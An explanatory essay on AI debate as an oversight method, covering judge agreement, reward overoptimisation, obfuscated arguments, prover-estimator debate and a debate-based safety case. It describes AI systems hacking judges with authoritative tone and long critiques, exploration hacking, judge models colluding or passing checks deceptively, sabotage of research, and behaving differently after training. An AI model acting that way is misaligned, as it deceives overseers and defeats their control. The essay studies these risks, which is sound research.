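Arnesen and colleagues used an untrained GPT-4o to judge their debaters and consultants at different stages of training. The correlation between win rates under GPT-4o and under the trained judge was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They conclude that debaters may have learned arguments that persuade judges in general, while consultants learned to exploit the particular judge that rewarded them.

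A correlation of 0.98 is compatible with a great deal of disagreement about individual debates. If three debaters win 30%, 50% and 70% of their debates under both judges, the correlation is 1. But if the judges' verdicts on each debater's debates are otherwise unrelated, they agree on 58%, 50% and 58% of them, or about 55% overall. When one judge wrongly gives a debater a win and wrongly denies it another, the debater's win rate doesn't change. The correlation also ignores differences in level, so it would still be 1 if the second judge accepted every consultant's answer 20 percentage points more often than the first.

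Arnesen and colleagues train debaters by comparing two speeches by the same debater for the same side, not by ranking debaters. Two judges could agree completely that the final debater is better than the initial one but disagree about which of two speeches by the same debater is better. Agreement on rankings is therefore more useful for choosing between finished debaters than for checking a reward.

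The range of debaters also affects the correlation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, points out that a high correlation is easier to get with a larger and more varied set of systems, even when the judge can't separate the best ones. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters ranged from 31% to 67%, while their consultants ranged only from 36% to 50%, which may explain part of the consultants' lower correlation. That correlation, 0.51, is still a reason to distrust the consultants' apparent progress, but the two kinds of training may differ less than they appear to.

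Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data, though not on debates. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbot replies, and had five prompted judges compare the same replies. The votes covered nine chatbots, so a ranking orders 36 pairs.

| Judge | Kappa with people's votes | Pairs of chatbots ranked in the opposite order from people |
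|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Haiku often disagreed with individual voters and still ranked the chatbots almost as they did. Luna's ranking was little better than a random order, which would reverse 18 pairs on average. Han and Kim had predicted in advance that rankings would mostly survive poor agreement on single verdicts, and by their own criterion they were wrong. (Each comparison had only one vote, so disagreement among users accounts for some of the low kappas.)

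A judge's random disagreements with people cancel out over enough verdicts, but a consistent preference for certain systems does not, and it can distort the ranking. For 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human favourite, Han and Kim checked how many verdicts each judge needed to pick that favourite reliably. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, fewer than people needed on some of them. Luna could not pick the favourite reliably on 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tried, of up to 100 verdicts.

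Nine systems are too few to tell from the ranking alone whether the model judges differ from people through random error or bias, since random errors could have produced every correlation that Han and Kim observed. They found the bias by looking at companies instead. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured chatbots from their own makers more than people did. This preference can't decide the winner when a model debates a copy of itself, but a preference for long or formal speeches can, and training would reward whichever copy wrote that way.

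### The missing human judges

Arnesen and colleagues used language models, not people, for every test of the trained debaters, so their study doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the trained judge's verdicts. The correlation of 0.98 is between two models from the same company, which may well reward the same things. The labels came from people, but they don't settle the question because those people had judged debates by other people and by stronger models, before any debater had trained against this judge. A fixed judge can become less reliable as such training continues, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' later experiments.

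The accuracy figures put only loose limits on how often the judge and people would agree. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 play both debaters, human judges were right 78% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was right on 77% of its debates. If people did as well on those debates as they did on GPT-4's, they could have agreed with the judge on anywhere from 55% to 99% of them.

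## What training against the predictor does to agreement

Researchers measure agreement on a sample of debates, but training then moves the debaters towards whatever the predictor scores highly. From then on, the important measure is the predictor's agreement with people on current-policy debates, the ones the debaters produce at the present stage of training. Agreement can fall even though the predictor stays the same, because it is now scoring different debates. This is an example of distribution shift, a change between the material researchers test a model on and the material they later apply it to. The shift is especially awkward here because the predictor's own scores, including the wrong ones, guide the change in the debates.

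### Picking the best of 64

Suppose a proposer can write many answers to a question, each leading to a finished debate transcript. The predictor agrees with people on 99% of these transcripts, so a random sample shows 99% agreement. In the other 1%, the predictor accepts an answer that people would reject, and it gives these transcripts its highest scores.

Now the proposer writes 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If even one of the 64 transcripts fools the predictor, the proposer keeps a fooling one. The chance of that is

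1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47,

so agreement on the selected transcripts is only about 53%. The table shows how this depends on the number of answers and on how rare the fooling transcripts are.

| Answers to choose from | Agreement if 1% of transcripts fool the predictor | Agreement if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 92% | 99% |
| 64 | 53% | 94% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 37% |

An ordinary check would probably miss transcripts that fool the predictor if they are rare. If 0.1% of transcripts fool it, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. But a proposer that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 transcripts would pick one that fools the predictor 63% of the time.

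The example makes a pessimistic assumption about where the errors rank. Transcripts that fool the predictor are ones it overrates, so they are more likely than others to be selected. If fooling the predictor were unrelated to getting a high score, 1% of the selected transcripts would fool it, no matter how many the proposer wrote. The opposite error, rejecting an answer that people would accept, doesn't cause this problem here, because an underrated transcript rarely gets the top score. Two predictors with 99% agreement can therefore produce very different results under the same selection, depending on which error they make. In a debate, however, the critic benefits when the predictor underrates an answer, so training also selects for that error.

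Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran a real version of this experiment in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, and a weaker Qwen model, acting as judge, gave the probability that each was correct. The researchers calculated which answer a proposer would keep if it picked the one the judge scored highest out of n, for n up to 20. On ten programming questions with no critic, picking from more answers raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On grid puzzles, the same procedure with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Selection helps when a judge gives its highest scores to correct answers, and an average over all its scores doesn't show whether it does.

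Researchers can also inflate agreement by tuning the judge on the same examples they use to measure it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the time. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge agreed with people on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

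### Rising reward and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in the ordinary training of chatbots. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It chose between the responses in 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller models to predict those choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. They found what they call overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward kept rising while the gold model's score rose at first and later fell.

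They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For picking the best of n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The best of 64 is therefore about 3.2 units away from the original, and even the best of 60,000 is only about 10. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

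gold score = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β governs the decline. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Because d is a square root, a team that goes to four times the best divergence has lost everything it gained. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and needed more divergence both to improve the model and to spoil it.

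Simple random error would not produce such a fall. If the predicted score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any predicted improvement is real. The prediction becomes increasingly inflated, but true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must have caused the fall. A small group of outputs with very large errors, as in the best-of-64 example, would be enough to cause it.

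One of their findings supports checking a predictor before training. They expected two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons to withstand optimisation equally well, and found weak evidence for this. Held-out loss is closely related to the agreement rate, so agreement measured before training may help a team judge which predictor is more robust, but it doesn't show how far the team can safely train.

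Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, take up how that limit depends on the amount of human data. They prove that the average improvement in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among possible responses, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a new question. The second term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and a system with no information about the others can do no better than average on them. The bound is roughly how far the best of 2pM random draws from a normal distribution would exceed the average.

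Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation gets no more information from the labels and is increasingly likely to exploit errors. More data helps only slowly, since doubling the achievable improvement requires raising M to the fourth power (with p at 1 and the constants ignored), for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people, and it explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. Nobody has estimated p for debates, so a team can't yet use the law to work out how far it can train against a predictor that learned from 1,600 transcripts. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

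### A frozen judge and a model that overtakes it

Kenton and colleagues observed the same pattern in debate-style training on competition mathematics, where they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both proposer and critic. The frozen judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the problem and the proposed solution.

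In the baseline, reward on held-out problems kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers declined steadily. This is judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval through its errors rather than through a better answer. The proposer learned to present its solutions as authoritative and already settled. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge.

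Reinforcement learning changes the proposer, so a tactic that works on one problem can spread to all the others. Picking the best of 64 can't cause this, because it leaves the proposer unchanged. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the gains in correct mathematics carried over to new problems much less well, while the gains in persuading the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A weakness that affects only a few debates in an agreement check could therefore affect most debates after training.

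With a critic, the correlation between verdicts and correct answers stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers themselves, which Kenton and colleagues used as an approximate upper limit, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that limit:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

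The 45% is rough because the upper limit comes from a single training run. The stability is more useful than the two extra points of accuracy. Without an answer key, a team can't see when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that doesn't lose accuracy when trained too long. But some of that stability may come from slower learning, since Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train the proposer.

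Because the standard was correct answers, not human verdicts, the results don't show whether agreement with people fell. If people would not have been swayed by the authoritative tone, agreement fell along with accuracy, and having people judge debates from the current policy would have revealed the problem. But if the tone would have swayed people too, agreement could have stayed high while the answers got worse.

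### How much the starting figures predict

Optimisation can also make a judge more accurate. In the original 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its bright pixels, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. They then froze the network and had two players, who could see the whole image, reveal three pixels each. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, because it could choose the pixels that best distinguished the true digit from the false one.

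The comparison exaggerates the gain because the judge chose among ten digits when shown random pixels, but between only two in the debate. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not commit to a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. The honest player won 74.4% of those games, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 15 points rather than 30.

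The pattern of errors also changed. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but most of the successful lies in the debates were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 4 as a 9, for example. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player had no way to show a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright. Someone who had studied the judge's mistakes on random pixels would not have predicted its accuracy in debate or which lies would succeed.

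*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested more directly how well the starting figures predict what happens in training. Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, using several frozen judges that saw a solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured each judge's starting quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The table shows five of the judges used with the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters).

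| Judge | Starting AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |

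By the end of training, the smallest judge accepted practically everything, so its verdicts matched the correct answers only about 2% of the time. Even the best judge in the table, with about 15 times as many parameters as the small model in training, came to accept almost half of the wrong answers. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the small model still didn't measurably improve, but its accuracy ended at 32%. Training against the judges therefore explains the steep falls in accuracy, but not the failure to improve.

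Judges that started with a higher AUC tended to be hacked less. Across all 12 combinations of judge and model, the rank correlation between starting AUC and the depth of judge hacking was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, so the relationship could be strong or quite weak. The Llama judge and the smaller Qwen judge started with nearly identical AUCs but ended up far enough apart to matter, with one accepting 76% of wrong answers and the other 86%. In a further test, Wang fixed the predictions before training against three new judges, and the results were inconclusive.

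A team choosing between two predictors should therefore still prefer the one that agrees with human judges more often on unselected debates. But the team can't tell from that agreement rate how many errors the predictor will make after training against it, or where they will occur.

### Whether an opponent exposes the errors

An obvious reply is that the opponent in a debate provides a defence that ordinary reward models lack. If a proposer finds an answer that fools the predictor, the critic has a strong incentive to point out the flaw, and the predictor scores a transcript that includes this objection.

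In the best-of-64 example, suppose the critic exposes nine in ten of the answers that would have fooled the predictor. The share of fooling transcripts falls from 1% to 0.1%, and agreement on the selected ones rises from 53% to 94%. But if the proposer searches through 640 answers instead of 64, agreement falls back to 53%. The critic therefore has to improve as the proposer does, which is why both are trained.

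Kenton and colleagues' main result supports the reply, and so does the increase in judge accuracy that Arnesen and colleagues observed while training debaters. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, adding a critic to the programming questions removed the harmful effect of selection: the proposer's win rate fell and its accuracy rose. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and the grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The most helpful critics found a specific input on which the program failed. On one question where no critic found such an input, choosing the most persuasive critique made the results worse.

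The two studies differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic helped about as much as one that picked its best critique from ten. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. The results probably differ because of how strongly the proposer was optimised. Picking the best of 20 leaves the proposer's abilities unchanged, so a fixed critic can still be effective, whereas a long training run gives the proposer time to learn what that critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that the benefits of a stronger critic may appear only under more optimisation.

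Training a critic adds another problem, because the critic is also rewarded for fooling the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and soon won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to their blog post. They solved this by limiting the critic's visible output to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, while leaving its private reasoning unlimited. They believe that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless there is some restriction of this kind.

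The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle mistake in a long solution. The digit experiment had a similar weakness, since the lies that survived were those the honest player had no permitted way to refute. Instructing critics to be honest did not replace the limit. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but those critics learned to object anyway because they were rewarded only for getting solutions rejected.

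Another experiment suggests that a critic may recognise the truth and still fail to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained critics with the correct answers. Critics trained to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but those trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. In such cases, better critics alone won't solve the problem, because the judge also has to be able to use what they say. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

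Letting the proposer reply to the critic can partly make up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Without a reply from the proposer, the weak judge's verdicts were much less reliable than the standard judge's, and the critic often won by inventing faults. When the proposer could reply, the weak judge's verdicts still started out less accurate, but they got worse at about the same rate as the standard judge's during training, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it did with the standard judge. The reply made no difference with the standard judge.

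Kenton and colleagues discuss a less encouraging result from Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B to debate in a similar game, with a weaker judge and an easier set of competition mathematics problems. Capping the model's reasoning at 768 tokens lowered its initial performance. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, but judge hacking got worse because the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

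Answers can improve while the judge deteriorates, because training mainly depends on correct answers scoring higher than wrong ones. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point about imperfect judges in general. In the following invented example, 70% of the proposer's answers are correct.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 87% |
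| After the critic learns to hack the judge | 30% | 5% | about 50% |

The judge is now right only about half the time, but a correct answer is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the proposer still has a reason to be right. In Wang's experiments, the judges instead accepted more and more wrong answers, and most of the models in the table above became less accurate. A fall in agreement on current-policy debates can therefore affect the final system very differently depending on whether the predictor has begun to reject answers that people accept or to accept answers that people reject.

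## The argument from agreement to alignment

Suppose a team's reward predictor agrees with people on 95% of debates, and the team wants to conclude that the system it trained against this predictor is aligned. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The predictor gives the same verdicts as people on the debates the team sampled.
2. It still does so on the debates that training produces.
3. People's verdicts on those debates match the truth or, where there is no answer key, people's considered judgment.
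4. When the verdicts are that good, honest argument is the winning strategy.
5. Training finds that strategy.
6. The system behaves in use as it did in training.

An agreement rate tests the first premise directly. It tests the second only if the sample consists of current-policy debates, because debaters learn to produce transcripts that the predictor overrates. It doesn't test the other four. The rate is calculated only from two lists of verdicts, so it would be the same if every answer marked correct were wrong, if the debaters had won by lying, or if the system changed its behaviour after training ended.

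Irving and colleagues claim only this for their check. They discuss the quality of human judgment and the behaviour of trained debaters as separate problems.

### Whether people are good enough judges

One reason for doubt is belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's existing beliefs rather than its logic. Irving and colleagues consider a debater who opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. A debate follows a single line of argument, so the opponent's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. For example, someone who thinks a medicine is dangerous may also distrust the agency whose figures show it is safe. A predictor trained on such a judge's verdicts would learn the same bias.

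In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments she couldn't have come up with and gives up a bias when a debater points it out, so debate takes her further than she could get alone. A judge who welcomes anything that supports his bias rewards debaters for reinforcing it. On this view, debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold. Irving and Askell call this model "only intuition". The range between strong and weak judges could be very wide, the threshold could vary from question to question, and they don't know which side of it people are on.

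Majority voting has a threshold of this kind that is easy to calculate. If 15 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 21% of the time.

Carro and colleagues found something like amplification when they instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief about a topic. In panels of three, reading a debate raised the accuracy of the copies with true beliefs from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered the accuracy of those with false beliefs from 10.9% to 3.9%. GPT-5.2 with a false belief also got worse, falling from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, and people with false beliefs improved even more. Debate therefore corrected some judges and misled others, as the threshold idea predicts. General ability doesn't seem to be what separates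 them, since GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than people when it had no instruction about what to believe. (A model told to hold a belief may also just be following the instruction.)

Keeping only confident verdicts might help. When Carro and colleagues counted only verdicts rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, though this discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. But in the detective-story debates that exploited a known bias, the most confident judges were wrong more often than right. A confidence filter may therefore work only until debaters learn which biases to exploit.

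Some protocols require the judge to know much less. In recursive debate, the debaters break a question into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can settle. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without reading the program.

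The judge now needs to know less, but the debaters choose which claim she sees. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They think the crucial test is how judges do in the worst case, on the claims a debater could steer them to. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because a judge who is wrong about 1% of claims offers little protection if a dishonest debater can usually steer the debate to one of them.

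Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a remedy, because a debater would then have to find a claim that fools most of the jurors at once. This depends on the jurors making different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate in juries of language models comparing pairs of answers, where a correlation of 1 would mean that the jurors are always right or wrong together. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of the small Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of the stronger MiniMax models. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, at least when every juror had the same prompt. Carro and colleagues' results are a little more hopeful, since discussion improved their mixed panels of seven models, but they varied the models and the jurors' invented backgrounds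 together, so they can't tell which helped.

An agreement rate does not show whether any of these remedies is in place. A predictor trained on a jury's verdicts could agree with that jury 90% of the time whether the jury was good or bad.

### Whether honesty wins

Even a perfect judge doesn't guarantee that honest debaters win. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if the best play by both sides always leads to a true answer. In their simplest model, the debaters take turns revealing facts and cannot lie, and the judge draws the right conclusion from what they reveal. They prove that N rounds are enough to make such a debate truth-promoting when the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of those facts.

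With fewer rounds, the result can be useless. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 11 tossed coins landed heads, and the debaters can reveal only ten coins between them. Whichever ten they choose, the judge should still give each answer a probability of 50%. She has made no mistake, and a predictor could match her perfectly, but the honest debater has no advantage.

The case for honesty rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, they hope that both debaters are honest at every Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. In their example debate about where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about other considerations,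 such as beaches or the weather, but if Alice had a better objection she would have used it. One short exchange between strong debaters is therefore evidence about all the exchanges they could have had.

Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an idealised judge, a procedure H that runs in polynomial time (roughly, its running time stays manageable as questions get longer). Alone, the judge can answer only the questions that H can work out. If one AI system supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle whether there is any x that makes H accept. If an opponent replies with y, the judge can settle whether there is an x that makes H accept whatever y is:

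∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Each additional statement adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many statements, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below one million, 41,538 of them below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits it in two, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime.

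### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob wins this debate because he can count the primes in each half himself. The theorem likewise assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption caused serious trouble in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

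Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that was published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, a dishonest debater says that the number is prime, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

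Together these claims would prove that the number is prime, because any whole number above 1 that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. If she could always tell, she could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but the challenge was designed to make finding one infeasible. She can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof.

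Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool anyone for long, since a judge can learn that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about icebergs. A dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it's wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Eventually she has assumed enough false but reasonable-sounding claims to support nearly any answer. The honest arguments were also long. Two that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had 20 to 30 steps with less than half expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

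Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. If neither debater knows where the mistake is, a judge who checks one step at random finds it 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, she sees a correct step, just as she would if all 100 were correct. A predictor would easily agree with her, since the step they both see is correct.

The problem may be common. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justifiably 90% confident of far more things than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because much of what experts know comes from experience.

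One possible solution is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. In the programming example, the AI system that wrote the code would have to supply documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that people can check may be much too long to write, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

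### The prover-estimator reply

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the game so that a flaw nobody can find counts against the debater who made the complicated argument. The prover, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give each claim a probability. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

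In the prime-number example, Bob knows that the two claims can't both be true, so he can give each a probability of 50%. Alice has to say which figure is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factors are either, so her guess is no better than chance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game:

- **Completeness.** A prover who is right, and who can break the question into solvable parts in a stable way, can win against any estimator.
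- **Soundness.** An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is obfuscated, with computing power comparable to the prover's.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't much affect the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims that all have to be true. If Bob lowers each from 100% to 99%, the probability that they are all true falls to 37%, so even a correct argument can lose. A conclusion that needs only 60 of the 100 claims would barely be affected. (In an earlier version, a mistake in the definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

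This is real progress, but part of the problem remains. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument that is unstable from a false one, so it rejects both. Rejecting some true arguments is safer than accepting false ones. But if most hard questions have only unstable arguments, debate will be safe but not very useful, and nobody knows how common such questions are.

The proof also takes human judgment for granted. It models the judge as an oracle, a source that answers any sufficiently simple question, and defines correct answers in terms of what the oracle says. It therefore doesn't protect against the judge's false beliefs.

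### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper considers an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

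The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues split judge error, which is part of the second claim, into two parts. Human judgments must not be systematically wrong about reality, and the model that simulates the human judges must not systematically depart from their judgments. If people are systematically wrong on at most 5% of questions and the model departs from them on at most another 3%, the model is wrong on at most 8%. Evidence that the model agrees with people can help establish only the 3% limit.

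Agreement is an imperfect measure even of that, because a single agreement rate mixes random errors with systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues care only about the systematic errors, since they expect random ones to cancel out over the course of training. Their main worry is a judge model that deliberately misrepresents what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Such a model could match people's judgments whenever a case looked like a check, so they would look for evidence that the judge model isn't capable of this deception.

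To address human error, they suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, but admit that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

The second claim also requires that honest step-by-step argument can reach the right answer. A researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may be correct but impossible to defend that way. A debater may also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part won't notice. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by saving a copy of the debater after each statement. The opponent could later question that copy, which would have no information about which part of the argument was now in dispute. Prover-estimator debate does not include this safeguard.

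### What training finds and what happens in use

Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters become honest, and with no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while. An agreement check during the honest period would not reveal this risk.

Buhl and colleagues are more worried about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A critic might know of a decisive objection and never raise it. The person and the predictor would then both accept the proposer's answer, and the debate would count as an agreement. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out, but one of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, they would take that as evidence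 that the proposer was not exploration hacking.

A system can also behave differently after training. For example, it might honestly answer the kinds of questions it debated in training, but quietly do worse work when someone presents a similar task as safety research.

Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the system for as long as it is in use. Developers continue to use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and they regularly retrain the system on the results. This works only in low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions between updates can do little damage. They argue that their isolated data centre is such a setting if successful sabotage takes many bad actions.

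A low average error rate doesn't by itself prevent those actions from happening together. If the system carries out 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions. That is an average of one per run, but a misaligned system could take them all in a single run. Buhl and colleagues recognise that their argument fails if runs can coordinate, so they reset the data centre after each one. They also acknowledge that a system might interfere with the reset, and that its copies might coordinate without communicating.

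They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It is also narrower than a full claim of alignment, because it defines honesty as giving correct answers and leaves out questions that involve value judgments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to deal with hazards throughout a system's life. The same criticism would apply to a team that measured agreement only once, at the end of training.

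### People as auditors

This argument assumes that the reward should reproduce what a human judge would have decided. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead expect the AI systems of one generation to provide the reward for training the next, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol.

On this view, the critic does not even have to argue honestly. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They would still say the debate had worked correctly if the critic lied, as long as the proposer's first answer ends up correct and aligned.

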